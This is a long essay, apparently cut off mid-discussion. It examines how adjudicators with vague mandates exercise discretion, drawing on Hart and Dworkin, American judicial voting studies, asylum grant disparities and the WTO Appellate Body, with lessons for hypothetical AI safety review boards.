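# Adjudicators with vague mandates as political actors, and what this means for AI safety review bodies

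## What vague standards leave to the people who apply them

Adjudicators decide whether particular conduct meets a standard. They include judges, arbitrators, licensing commissions and the panels that social media companies set up to review deleted posts. Their mandates often contain undefined terms such as "fair", "adequate" or "acceptable risk". Governments and companies have begun to set up AI safety review bodies with similarly vague mandates, to judge whether a model, or its developer's practice, meets a safety standard. Whoever applies such a term has to decide what it means. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades over how much choice that involves, whether that choice makes adjudicators policymakers, and which institutional rules keep it in check.

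### Vehicles in the park

The stock example is a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, which the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart explained that a general word has a core of settled meaning, which covers the instances nobody doubts, and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this property open texture. A legal or institutional standard is open-textured when its words settle the clear cases and leave the others to whoever applies it.

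Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, who had used it in 1945 for the possibility of vagueness in concepts about the physical world. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men described different phenomena, and that translators caused some of the confusion by omitting "of concepts" when they translated Waismann's German phrase, "the porosity of concepts", into English. This matters little for institutions, because Hart's point about rules does not depend on Waismann's work.

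The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller raised a more important objection, aimed at the supposedly clear core. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the ban was meant for it. According to Schauer, Fuller took Hart to be resting the core on the ordinary meaning of single words. Hart later conceded, as Dajović notes in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, that a rule's agreed purpose can settle a case its words leave open. Fuller's truck shows that purpose can also cast doubt on a case where the wording seemed clear. The size of the penumbra therefore depends on how far people agree about what the rule is for, so it will be large for a body whose own purpose is in dispute.

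Hart thought careful drafting could not settle every case in advance, because legislators are "men, not gods." They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they never fully settle their own aims. Whoever banned vehicles was thinking of cars and of quiet. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, somebody has to decide for the first time how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. Hart thought a legal system needs firm rules that people can apply without asking an official, but also needs to leave some issues open until a concrete case shows what is at stake. His example was the duty to take "due care" in negligence law, where nobody can list in advance all the situations that call for care, or the interests that somebody will have to sacrifice in each.

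Hart did not think judges could decide open cases however they pleased. In a Harvard lecture in November 1956, he placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a fixed rule. (Most scholars believed the lecture was lost until *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* described the copies Shaw had found in the law school's archives.) A guest who picks a martini over a sherry because she likes the taste exercises no discretion, and neither does someone who stands up for the national anthem. Discretion in Hart's sense is a choice that the chooser can defend with reasons. He also separated express discretion, which legislators knowingly grant with a phrase like "due care", from tacit discretion, which arises when a rule turns out to have two readings. A safety board with the word "acceptable" in its charter has express discretion. For studying institutions, it is better to define discretion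 more thinly, as the freedom to choose between outcomes that the standard equally permits, because this definition does not assume that the chooser reasons well.

### Dworkin's reply

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have this freedom, at least in the form he took Hart to mean. Shapiro (2007), in *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*, reconstructs the argument, which Dworkin first made in 1967. On Dworkin's reading, Hart held that law consists only of rules, so a judge who finds no clear rule has to step outside the law. Dworkin answered that law also contains principles. A valid rule decides any case it applies to, whereas a principle only adds weight in favour of a result, so when principles conflict the judge has to find the side with the greater total weight. He illustrated this with *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, a 1960 New Jersey case about injuries from a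 defective car. The buyer had signed a waiver of liability, and the court knew of no rule that allowed it to ignore the waiver. It held the manufacturer liable anyway, reasoning that freedom of contract has limits and that carmakers have a special obligation to the public. Dworkin argued that the judges regarded themselves as bound throughout, even though no rule bound them.

Dworkin distinguished three senses of discretion, two weak and one strong. In the first weak sense, a decision calls for judgement, as when a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. In the second, no official has the power to reverse the decision. In the strong sense, the authority has set no standard for the choice, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men. Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in both weak senses but denied that they have it in the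 strong one.

In a reply published after his death, Hart called it a "serious mistake" not to have stressed that legal standards can count without being conclusive. He said that he had never limited law to all-or-nothing rules, and he still maintained that judges have a "limited law-creating discretion". *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) defends him on that last point. The sergeant takes orders from a lieutenant, but an appeal court that sets a precedent for later panels of the same court has no such superior, so it is hard to see what it would mean for that court to be "not bound by standards set by the authority".

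Dworkin was right that a vague word does not leave officials free to decide however they like. An official who has to judge what is "reasonable" must still deal with earlier decisions and with what the law treats as reasonable elsewhere. But Hart's point also survives, because principles don't come with fixed weights. Even if one weighting is the best, two conscientious people can disagree about which it is, and then a vote settles the matter. Whether the losing side was wrong in law or merely outvoted may be decisive for a philosopher. But for anyone designing a review body, the most important of the three senses of discretion is probably the power to decide without review, which Shiner sets aside as irrelevant to his argument.

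### Fixing the content early or late

Legislators can avoid much of this by writing a rule. They can set a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour instead of telling drivers to keep to a reasonable speed and letting a court decide afterwards whether a driver did. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by whether lawmakers fix the content before people act or an adjudicator fixes it afterwards. He argued that rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to find out the right speed in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the people who must guess what they require and for the adjudicator who applies them to past conduct. When people can work out cheaply what a rule requires, they are also more likely to behave as lawmakers intended.

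A rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times, because lawmakers only have to do the initial research once. For rare or fast-changing conduct, they may put a lot of work into a rule that nobody ever needs, or one that is out of date before anyone needs it.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed that content is. A rule can be as crude as a ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computing power, and a one-word standard can grow, case by case, into doctrine as intricate as a legal code.

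The timing also determines who decides. Shiner, drawing on Schauer, describes rules as devices for allocating power. A legislature that fills a statute with "fair", "reasonable" and "due" gives much of the power over outcomes to the body that applies it. Legislators may do so because they lack information, or because "reasonable" was the only word both sides would vote for, which leaves their disagreement to the adjudicator.

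### An invented board

Suppose legislators create a three-member board and order it to bar any AI model that poses an "unreasonable risk". A developer submits a model. The members, Adams, Brandt and Castro, study the same evidence and agree that the chance of someone using the model to cause a mass-casualty event is between 0.2% and 2% a year, or between one event in 500 years and one in 50.

They still disagree about release. Adams would not accept more than 0.1% a year from any commercial product, and votes to bar the model. Brandt expects the model to speed up medical research so much that he would tolerate 3%, and votes to release it. Castro would accept at most 1%, which falls inside the range, so she cannot decide until she knows more.

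Better testing would help Castro, who would vote for release if it narrowed the range to between 0.2% and 0.5%, and against if it pointed to 1.5% or more. No result within the agreed range would change Adams's or Brandt's vote. The likelihood of the misuse is a factual question that experts can answer well or badly, though the event is so rare that they have little chance to check their estimates. How large a chance of mass death people should accept, for what benefit, and who should bear that risk are value judgements. The word "unreasonable" doesn't settle either kind of question, and the two correspond roughly to Hart's two handicaps, ignorance of fact and unsettled aims.

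The two are not completely separate. Over ten years, the same yearly figures come to about 2% and 18%, if the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last. A member who thinks in decades may therefore react differently from one who thinks in years. Someone also has to choose whether to act on the middle or the top of the range. More evidence can narrow the range, but it can't determine how cautious to be. If a rival model already gives attackers the same help, the board must decide whether "risk" means the total danger or only what this release adds.

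Dworkin's principles would also have some effect. If the same legislators license chemical plants only where the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in 10,000, Adams can argue from the law and not just from her own caution, and Brandt is obliged to answer her argument.

If the legislators had written a rule barring every model with a yearly risk above 0.5%, they would have taken the choice of ceiling away from the board. But 0.5% also lies inside the agreed range, so members who wanted the model released would have a motive to argue for low estimates. The dispute over values could then continue within the risk assessment, where outsiders would find it harder to spot.

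### Three meanings of "political"

Critics who call such a board political may mean that it makes policy by choosing between contested values in a way that guides later cases. If the board releases the model and publishes its view that a 2% risk is tolerable, the next developer will cite that figure.

They may mean instead that its decisions are preference-driven, so that deciders with different views reach different results on similar facts. If a second Brandt replaced Adams, the same file would lead to release. Partisanship is the special case in which those views align with party, and researchers have looked for it mainly in the votes of American judges. Hart's remark that judges do not generally "intrude their personal preferences" concerns this second sense, and only a record of decisions can support it.

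A third complaint is that the board is strategic, meaning that its members adjust their decisions to suit the people who control their appointments and funding, or who can override the board or refuse to comply with it. A strategic member's vote may not follow the evidence or her own values. Castro, for example, might come to believe that the risk is 1.5% and vote for release anyway because a minister will decide next month whether to reappoint her.

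Adjudicators can be political in one of these ways without being political in the others. A board whose members all favor a 1% ceiling, and would be replaced by people who favor it too, makes policy every time it applies that ceiling, even though its decisions aren't partisan. A panel that hears a single dispute, gives no reasons and binds nobody afterwards can split on party lines without making policy. A member who postpones an awkward case until the budget has passed is acting strategically, though she has set no precedent and may have no strong view of the case. So a run of unanimous decisions is weak evidence that a board isn't making policy, and a published code of reasons does not show that its members would resist a threat to their jobs.

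### Three controls on discretion

Other institutions can restrain an adjudicator in three main ways. They can choose its members, renew or end their terms and, often, set its budget. They can reverse a decision or rewrite the standard behind it, through appeal or override. They can also leave a decision unenforced, since most adjudicators depend on others, such as police, ministries or the companies concerned, to carry out what they decide.

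How hard a control is to use matters as much as whether it exists. A minister who can dismiss the board by letter has more control over it than a legislature that needs a two-thirds majority to do so. World Trade Organization members could block an Appellate Body ruling only by consensus, which had to include the winning side.

Political scientists often analyse these arrangements with principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a task to an agent and keeps the power to change the terms. According to Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, the theory predicts that an agent will be obedient when the principal can easily monitor it, its members serve short terms and the principal can easily rewrite the mandate. Under the opposite conditions, the agent will be independent. Some scholars go further and expect international judges to censor themselves, so that governments never have to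 carry out a threat.

Alter doubts this, partly because the theory is hard to refute. Its supporters have argued both that governments control the European Court of Justice, because its judges need reappointment after fairly short terms, and that the court is fairly autonomous, because governments must be unanimous to change the rules it interprets. If a court rules as governments wish, the judgment alone doesn't show whether the judges feared the governments or honestly agreed with them.

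Alter's alternative starts from the reasons people delegate. Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, distinguished delegating to save effort from delegating to gain credibility. Someone who wants to save effort picks a loyal agent and controls it closely. Someone who wants to convince a third party that the decision will be fair needs a decider who visibly does not take instructions. Alter calls this second kind of decider a trustee. Principals choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation, let them use their own best judgement, and have them act on behalf of a beneficiary other than the principal, such as the public. A trustee who departs from the principal's wishes may therefore be doing the job properly, whereas an agent who does so has failed at it.

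Alter argues that threats work less well on trustees. Governments usually have to agree among themselves before they can punish one, and a professional who believes her reputation is at stake may prefer punishment to giving in. Critics therefore turn to persuasion or publicly attack the trustee's legitimacy. Alter adds that governments still have influence when they appoint trustees, and that judges who want compliance consider how those who must carry out their rulings will receive them.

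When legislators delegate powers to make their commitments credible, they do not always attach fewer constraints. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European law that gave powers to the European Commission. He expected to find fewer legal constraints where the purpose was credibility, but generally found more. Formal constraints are not the same as actual interference, but the result suggests that the reasons founders give for creating a body are not a reliable guide to its independence.

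The invented board could be either kind. Legislators who only want someone to check test results against a fixed limit need an agent. If they want the public to trust a decision to release a dangerous model, they have reason to appoint respected scientists and then leave them alone. But while a scientist's reputation is a reason to trust the estimate of 0.2% to 2%, it gives her no special authority over whether the ceiling should be 0.1% or 3%. She has to decide that too, because the standard is the word "unreasonable" rather than a number.

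## American judges: do their votes on vague law follow politics?

The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches and guarantees "due process of law", and federal judges decide what those words require. The president nominates each judge and the Senate votes on whether to confirm them. Others have little control over judges after that, because they serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. Congress can respond to a ruling on a statute by rewriting the statute, but a Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution stands unless the Court overrules it or two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states agree to amend the text. Judges do depend on the president and the states to carry out their decisions. Their votes are published under their names, so political scientists have been able to test for decades whether those votes follow politics.

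### Scoring the justices

The boldest answer comes from the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, whose "attitudinal model" holds that Supreme Court justices compare the facts of a case with their own ideological values and vote accordingly. On this view, William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was very conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was very liberal. Supporters think the model suits the Supreme Court unusually well because no higher court reviews the justices' decisions, few justices want another job, and they choose which cases to hear.

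A researcher who calls Rehnquist conservative because of his votes can't then use his conservatism to explain them. Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, avoided this circularity by scoring justices on what newspapers wrote before the Senate confirmed them. They collected editorials from two left-leaning papers, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and two right-leaning ones, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. A nominee whom the editorials unanimously treated as conservative scored −1, a moderate 0, and a unanimous liberal +1. Segal and Cover then compared the scores with how often each justice took the liberal side in civil liberties cases, for example by voting for a criminal defendant or for someone who claimed discrimination.

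Across the 18 justices from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy, the correlation between the scores and the votes was 0.80, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the scores don't help predict the votes. Psychologists who compare people's attitudes with their behaviour typically find a correlation of about 0.3, according to Segal's *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* (2017).

Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1994), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of Justices Revisited*, added more justices and turned the relationship into a formula. For justices from Earl Warren to Clarence Thomas, the expected percentage of liberal votes in civil liberties cases was about 51 plus 25 times the editorial score. A nominee at −1 should vote liberal about 26% of the time, and one at +1 about 76%. The formula gave David Souter 42.6%, close to his actual 41.7%, but its typical error was about 13 points.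 Editorial scores were a much poorer guide to the votes of justices appointed by Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, with a correlation of only 0.46. A separate formula fitted to those earlier justices gave William O. Douglas, whom the *Wall Street Journal* had described in moderate terms, 54%, but he voted liberal 88% of the time. The scores may have been at fault rather than the model, because editorial writers in the 1930s and 1940s rarely discussed civil liberties.

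For eight justices of the more recent Court under Chief Justice John Roberts, Segal found a correlation of 0.94. Justices may have become more ideological, but Segal also suggests that presidents now choose nominees more carefully, and that newspapers publish more and better-informed editorials about them, which would make the scores more accurate.

A correlation this high is hard to reconcile with the view that a justice's politics make no difference. But it is based on averages over many cases and doesn't show why a justice votes as she does. An editorial writer who calls a nominee conservative may mean that she opposes abortion, or that she reads the Constitution according to its original meaning. If that method usually leads her to conservative results, the correlation will look the same whether she is following the method or her policy preferences. Her votes would count as preference-driven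 either way, but they would support the attitudinal model only if she were following her policy preferences.

### Unanimous decisions and hard cases

Judges usually deny that their votes are political. In May 2026, Chief Justice Roberts complained that people see the justices, inaccurately in his view, as "truly political actors". The term that ended a few weeks later offers evidence for both views. According to *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* (Fritze, 2026), the Court issued opinions in 58 cases and was unanimous in 25 (43%), close to its 20-year average of 45%. In 13 cases the six conservatives outvoted the three liberals, more than twice as many as the year before. Those cases included decisions to uphold bans on transgender athletes in girls' sports and to let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

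Other major decisions crossed party lines. Three conservatives, including two of President Trump's appointees, joined the liberals to strike down his emergency tariffs, and a slightly different group of three joined them to uphold birthright citizenship. According to an essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, three or four Republican appointees dissented in another 11 cases. The essay attributes the splits to legal method: most of the justices believe the Constitution gives the president control of the executive branch, so they let him fire agency heads, but they do not believe he can rewrite laws by himself.

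This is a good reply to the claim that party decides every case, but a weaker defence of the Court's neutrality where the stakes are highest. Fritze (2026) notes in *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* that unanimous cases usually involve more technical questions with far less reach, and that the count of 6–3 splits leaves out emergency rulings, in which the two wings divide more often. A unanimous Court can still make policy. All nine justices agreed that the government could not disarm a Texas man merely because he frequently smoked marijuana, which set a limit on gun laws that lower courts now have to apply.

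The way cases reach the Court also affects every such count. People seldom sue when they know they will lose, or appeal when they have clearly lost. The justices accept fewer than 1% of the petitions they receive. Most of the remaining cases are disputes in which good lawyers can argue for either side. *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model*, a post on the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that ideology drives votes in ambiguous cases but law does much to determine which cases the Court hears. It makes this point against people who cite the model to show that law hardly matters. Hart would have expected this, since he thought judges had to choose only where the settled meaning of the words did not decide the case.

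In 2003 Howard Gillman, another political scientist, made a narrower objection, that Segal and Spaeth had tested their model only on civil liberties cases, where it works best. He challenged them to try a random sample of all the Court's decisions. They tested it on nearly every case, and the correlation fell from 0.758 to 0.757. This answers his objection, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because every case in the larger set had also been contentious enough to reach the Court.

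### Three judges drawn at random

The federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, cannot pick their cases in the same way. They assign cases at random to panels of three judges, so Democratic and Republican appointees should receive similar cases on average. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, treated this as a natural experiment. They chose fields where they expected ideology to matter, such as abortion, affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation, and classed each vote as stereotypically liberal or conservative. They used the appointing president's party as a stand-in for each judge's ideology.

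Democratic appointees voted liberal 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. Because cases were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is much smaller than the usual talk of partisan judges suggests. On average, replacing a Republican appointee with a Democratic one would produce about one extra liberal vote for every eight votes cast.

The mix of judges on the panel mattered more. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61% of the time. The figure was 50% with one Republican appointee, 39% with two and 34% with three. Two Democratic appointees can outvote a Republican colleague, yet their panels reached liberal results 11 points less often than all-Democratic ones. In most fields the party of a judge's two colleagues predicted her vote at least as well as her own party did. Sunstein and his co-authors offer several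 explanations. The lone judge may persuade the others, or may threaten to point out in a dissent that they are ignoring the law. She may also decide that dissenting isn't worth the trouble, or trade her vote for a more moderate opinion. Their figures cannot show which of these happened.

Some of these explanations are strategic. For instance, a judge might soften her position to avoid a dissent that would attract the Supreme Court's attention. Kim tested this in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, using sex discrimination cases under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, and found no support for it. But judges on mixed panels did vote differently depending on how the panel's preferences compared with those of their whole circuit, the regional court they belong to. The full circuit can rehear a panel's case, so the judges may have been anticipating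 how their colleagues would respond. They may also have been following local precedents those colleagues had written, as appeal judges are supposed to do.

Sunstein and his co-authors found no party gap in three fields where they had expected one: criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken property without paying for it, and claims that Congress had exceeded its power to regulate commerce. They did find a gap on abortion and the death penalty, but it didn't depend on which colleagues the judges sat with, apparently because the judges held their views too strongly. In a later book, whose first chapter is *Studying Judges with Numbers* (2006), Sunstein, Schkade and two colleagues concluded that law constrains judges even in hard cases. In the three fields without a gap, a lawyer would certainly learn more from the precedents than from who appointed the judge. Yet presidents of both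 parties may also have picked judges with similar views on crime, and counting votes doesn't show whether judges agreed because they shared views or because they followed the law.

Lower-court judges also have reasons for restraint that Supreme Court justices lack. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, by Epstein, Landes and Posner, lists four: they don't have the last word, they hope for promotion, they hear a different mix of cases, and they are less visible. The founders of a review body can choose whether to include controls like the first two. Epstein, Landes and Posner found that ideology had a strong and growing influence at the Supreme Court, where those two controls are absent.

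Judges' politics also affect how they treat other adjudicators. Courts were supposed to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. Had judges followed that rule closely, their own views should have mattered little. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, in *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?* (2006), examined how appeal judges had treated the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board between 1990 and 2004. Republican appointees were more likely to strike down an agency's decision when it was liberal or came from a Democratic administration, and the differences between the parties grew when judges sat only with appointees of their own party. On the Supreme Court, the most conservative justices upheld agencies more often after George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton, while the least conservative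 upheld them less often. "Reasonable" is itself a vague word, so the rule gave judges a new standard to disagree about.

### Asylum and the luck of the draw

Immigration judges hear asylum claims before any appeal, so they see many weak and strong cases that would never reach a higher court. To win, an applicant must show past persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Congress did not define persecution, so the judge has to decide how much violence or threat qualifies. She also has to decide whether she believes the applicant.

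In *Refugee Roulette*, Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007) compared how often different officials granted asylum to people of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Grant rates also varied at the earlier stage, when officers interview applicants outside court. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%.

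Luck cannot produce a spread like Miami's unless the judges heard very few cases. A judge who decides 100 cases, each with a 40% chance of success, will usually grant between 30 and 50. Judges in the same court are easier to compare than judges in different cities, to the extent that the court assigns cases randomly. TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that analyses government records, points out that nationalities and access to lawyers vary from place to place and that both strongly affect results.

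The Government Accountability Office (2008), which audits the federal government for Congress, tried to adjust statistically for such differences between cases. It looked separately at "affirmative" applicants, who come forward on their own, and "defensive" ones, who claim asylum to resist deportation. After adjustment, affirmative applicants in San Francisco were still 12 times as likely to succeed as those in Atlanta. Within 14 of 19 courts for affirmative cases, and 13 of 19 for defensive ones, the most generous judge was at least four times as likely to grant asylum as the strictest. Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the typical difference between judges, but which judge an applicant drew clearly mattered a great deal.

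None of this proves that the judges were following their politics. Suppose four judges in one court grant 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of similar claims. If Republican administrations appointed the two strictest judges and Democratic administrations the other two, the average gap between the parties is 40 points. If Republicans instead appointed the judges at 20% and 80%, both parties' appointees average 50% and there is no gap, but an applicant's chances still depend just as much on which judge hears the claim. The judges may differ in how readily they believe a frightened witness, or in how they read reports about the applicant's country.

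To separate ideology from inconsistency, a researcher needs a measure of each judge's views that doesn't come from the judge's asylum decisions, as Segal and Cover had for the justices. The researcher can then check, on randomly assigned cases, how much of the spread is correlated with that measure. The rest comes from other stable differences between judges, or from the same judge treating similar cases differently on different days. Schoenholtz and colleagues did part of this, and found that a judge's gender and work before joining the bench both strongly affected an applicant's chances. But past work is at best a rough guide to ideology, because a former government prosecutor may have stricter politics than a former defence lawyer, but may also have seen more false claims.

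The distinction affects how a government should respond. Schoenholtz and colleagues rejected quotas for asylum grants and recommended more thorough training and more effective, independent appellate review. Training might bring judges' decisions closer together if the judges misunderstand the law or the evidence. It would do less for judges who understand both but disagree about how much suffering counts as persecution.

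### Judges whom the Attorney General can dismiss

Despite their title, immigration judges are employees of the Justice Department. The Attorney General, a member of the president's cabinet, appoints and removes them, and can overrule the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from their decisions. In 2018 Jeff Sessions used that power in the case of a Salvadoran woman whose husband had abused her, and wrote that victims of domestic or gang violence would generally not qualify for asylum. Merrick Garland, President Biden's Attorney General, withdrew that ruling in 2021, although the phrase at issue, "particular social group", had not changed.

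The second Trump administration fired nearly 100 immigration judges in 2025, and many others left, according to NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026). Even after new hiring, the permanent bench shrank from 726 judges in February 2025 to 553 a year later, and twelve courts lost more than half their judges. Most of the judges it fired had a background in defending immigrants or in civil rights, according to Townhall's *Immigration Courts Are Bleeding Judges, Leaving Millions of Cases in Limbo* (2026), which cites NPR's analysis. Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen report in *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court* that the Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary replacements, and that the Justice Department advertised on its website for a "deportation judge".

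In an April 2026 statement, the White House boasted of replacing "activist judges" and presented the fall in asylum grants as a correction, according to Business Standard's *US asylum rates plunge to 7% under Trump, 'activist' judges replaced* (2026). The Justice Department told NPR that under Biden the courts had been forced to grant a "de facto amnesty", and that it was now following the law. Arwen Swink, a San Francisco judge whom the department fired, told NPR that the dismissals were a warning to every remaining judge to apply the law as the administration interpreted it.

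Asylum grant rates fell from more than 50% early in Biden's term to 32% at its end and 5.5% in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Fitzpatrick and colleagues put the national rate for 2026 lower, at 2.1%, perhaps because they count cases that ended without a ruling on the merits.

Replacing the judges explains part of the fall, but probably not all of it. TRAC found that only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year had served before Trump returned to office. If those judges had kept granting asylum at the old average of 32%, the new judges had granted none, and everyone had heard the same number of cases, the overall rate would still have been about 14%. The judges who stayed may have been stricter than average to begin with, but replacement alone could explain the actual rate of 5.5% only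 if they had already been granting asylum in about 13% of their cases.

TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021–2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Because these are the same judges, new appointments cannot explain the change. Fear of dismissal might explain it. If so, this would be strategic behaviour on a scale that nobody has found among federal judges with life tenure.

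But other causes could also explain the fall in grant rates. Rates began falling under Biden, before the firings, so some of the 33 points must date from then. TRAC notes that denial rates also depend on the types of cases a judge receives, whether the government is detaining the applicant, and current immigration policy. A judge who applies a stricter binding ruling from the Attorney General may be obeying the law as it now stands, even if she doesn't fear for her job. A sharper test would measure how each judge's decisions on similar claims changed after the administration dismissed her colleagues, and compare that with the change among judges in courts that lost nobody. New legal rulings would affect both groups, but fear should have more effect on the judges who lost colleagues. The comparison would miss the effect of fear if it had spread across the whole country.

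With 94% of claims failing, judges' overall grant rates can't vary as much as they once did. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, defended the earlier variation: "That's what independent adjudication looks like." Schoenholtz and colleagues had treated much the same variation as a defect. Both views were probably right, because independent judges will disagree, and some of their disagreements will be arbitrary. Dismissing judges can make the rest conform without making them better at recognising persecution.

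## The WTO Appellate Body: hard to overrule, then left without members

The Appellate Body hears appeals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva. No government can dismiss its members, and until December 2019 no government could stop one of its rulings from taking effect unless all the others agreed. The United States still shut it down, by blocking every appointment to its empty seats.

The WTO's 166 members have signed treaties on tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade. When one member accuses another of breaking them, a temporary panel, usually of three people, decides the case, and either side can appeal on points of law. Many of the treaties' terms leave room for interpretation. For example, a government that wants to tax unusually cheap imports must first make a "fair comparison" of prices. It may also act against foreign subsidies that come from a "public body", a term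 the treaties don't define.

### Opposite rules for rulings and appointments

The WTO's dispute settlement treaty, the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, gives the Appellate Body seven seats and assigns three members to each appeal. Members must be recognised experts with no ties to any government. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all the WTO's member states, appoints them for four years and can reappoint them once. It appoints by consensus, so a single state can block an appointment by formally objecting.

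The same committee has to adopt each ruling before it binds anyone, but here consensus protects the adjudicators, because a ruling fails only if every state at the meeting rejects it. Negotiators wrote this rule because losing governments could block rulings under the trade agreement that the WTO replaced. The Appellate Body cannot enforce its decisions. The losing state normally gets no more than 15 months to change its law or practice. If it does nothing, the committee can authorise the winner to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs.

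States that dislike a ruling can also try to change the law behind it. The agreement that founded the WTO lets members adopt a binding interpretation of a treaty by a three-fourths vote, which now requires 125 votes. They have never done this, and in practice they decide almost everything by consensus. The drafters tried to limit the Appellate Body in advance by stating that its rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the treaties, but the same article tasks the dispute system with clarifying what those treaties mean.

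### How far a ruling can stray

A simple model shows how much freedom a voting rule gives an adjudicator. The model places every reading of a treaty on a line from 0, where governments may tax cheap imports as they please, to 10, where they can hardly tax them at all. Three states prefer readings at 3, 5 and 8, and each state likes a ruling less the further it is from that state's position.

Suppose the states can override a ruling only if all three agree, and the adjudicator rules at 7. The states at 3 and 5 would prefer a lower ruling, but the state at 8 refuses. Any ruling from 3 to 8 is equally safe from override, because changing it would leave at least one state worse off. A ruling of 9 would not survive, since all three prefer 8. An adjudicator who wanted 9 and foresaw this would act strategically and rule at 8, giving up very little.

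If two votes out of three are enough to overrule the adjudicator, the states at 3 and 5 will overrule the ruling at 7, because they both prefer 5. A ruling of 4 would be overruled too, since the states at 5 and 8 also prefer 5. Only a ruling of 5 survives, because any move away from it has just one supporter. Majority rule therefore removes the five-point range the adjudicator could choose from under unanimity.

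The WTO's three-fourths rule lies between the two. If all 166 members were ranked by how low or high a reading they prefer, moving a ruling would take 125 members who want a lower reading or 125 who want a higher one. Any ruling between the positions of the 42nd and 125th members would stand, a range that covers roughly the middle half of the membership. The members' habit of deciding by consensus widens the range further.

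The state at 3 therefore cannot overturn a ruling at 7 by a vote. But if appointments need its consent, it can refuse every candidate until the others offer one who is likely to rule lower, or until nobody is left to rule. Whether this benefits the state depends on what happens without an adjudicator. If each state then follows its own reading, the state at 3 can tax imports as it likes, but its own exporters lose their protection against everyone else. A large economy can threaten retaliation by itself, so it gives up less than a small one. With four-year terms, blocking appointments can also empty the body within four years, whereas it might take decades if judges had life tenure.

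### Zeroing

The United States' longest dispute with the Appellate Body was over "zeroing", a method of calculating anti-dumping duties. Exporters "dump" goods when they sell them abroad for less than they charge at home, and WTO rules let the importing country add a duty to make up the difference if its own industry suffers. Suppose a steelmaker charges $100 a tonne at home and sells two tonnes in the United States, one for $90 and one for $110. Its average export price is $100, so on average it has not dumped anything. With zeroing, US officials count $10 of dumping on the first tonne and treat the minus $10 on the second as zero. The total is then $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, so they can charge a duty of 5%.

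The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. In a first investigation, officials normally have to compare the average home price with an average of "all comparable export transactions", or compare sales one by one. The word "all" suggests that the $110 tonne should count in full. But the word appears only in the rule on averages, and the agreement is less specific about the yearly reviews in which the United States recalculates its duties.

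Article 17.6(ii) of the agreement also sets a special standard of review. If a provision has "more than one permissible interpretation", the panel must accept a government's measure that rests on any of them. This rule resembles the deference that American courts owed to federal agencies until 2024. US negotiators pushed for it to protect their own trade officials, as Lester explains in *Would the United States Join the MPIA?*, a paper on the substitute appeals system that some states later set up.

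The Appellate Body first ruled against zeroing in 2001, in a case India had brought over European duties on bed linen. It relied on the word "all", and in 2004 it applied the same reasoning to American duties on Canadian lumber. Over the next few years it extended the ban to comparisons of individual sales and to the yearly reviews, where it could no longer rely on that word. It reasoned instead that a dumping margin belongs to an exporter's product as a whole, so officials may not ignore some of the sales. Some panels found that the agreement allowed zeroing in these settings, but the Appellate Body reversed them. In 2008, in a dispute over Mexican stainless steel, it held that panels should follow its earlier rulings unless they have "cogent reasons" not to.

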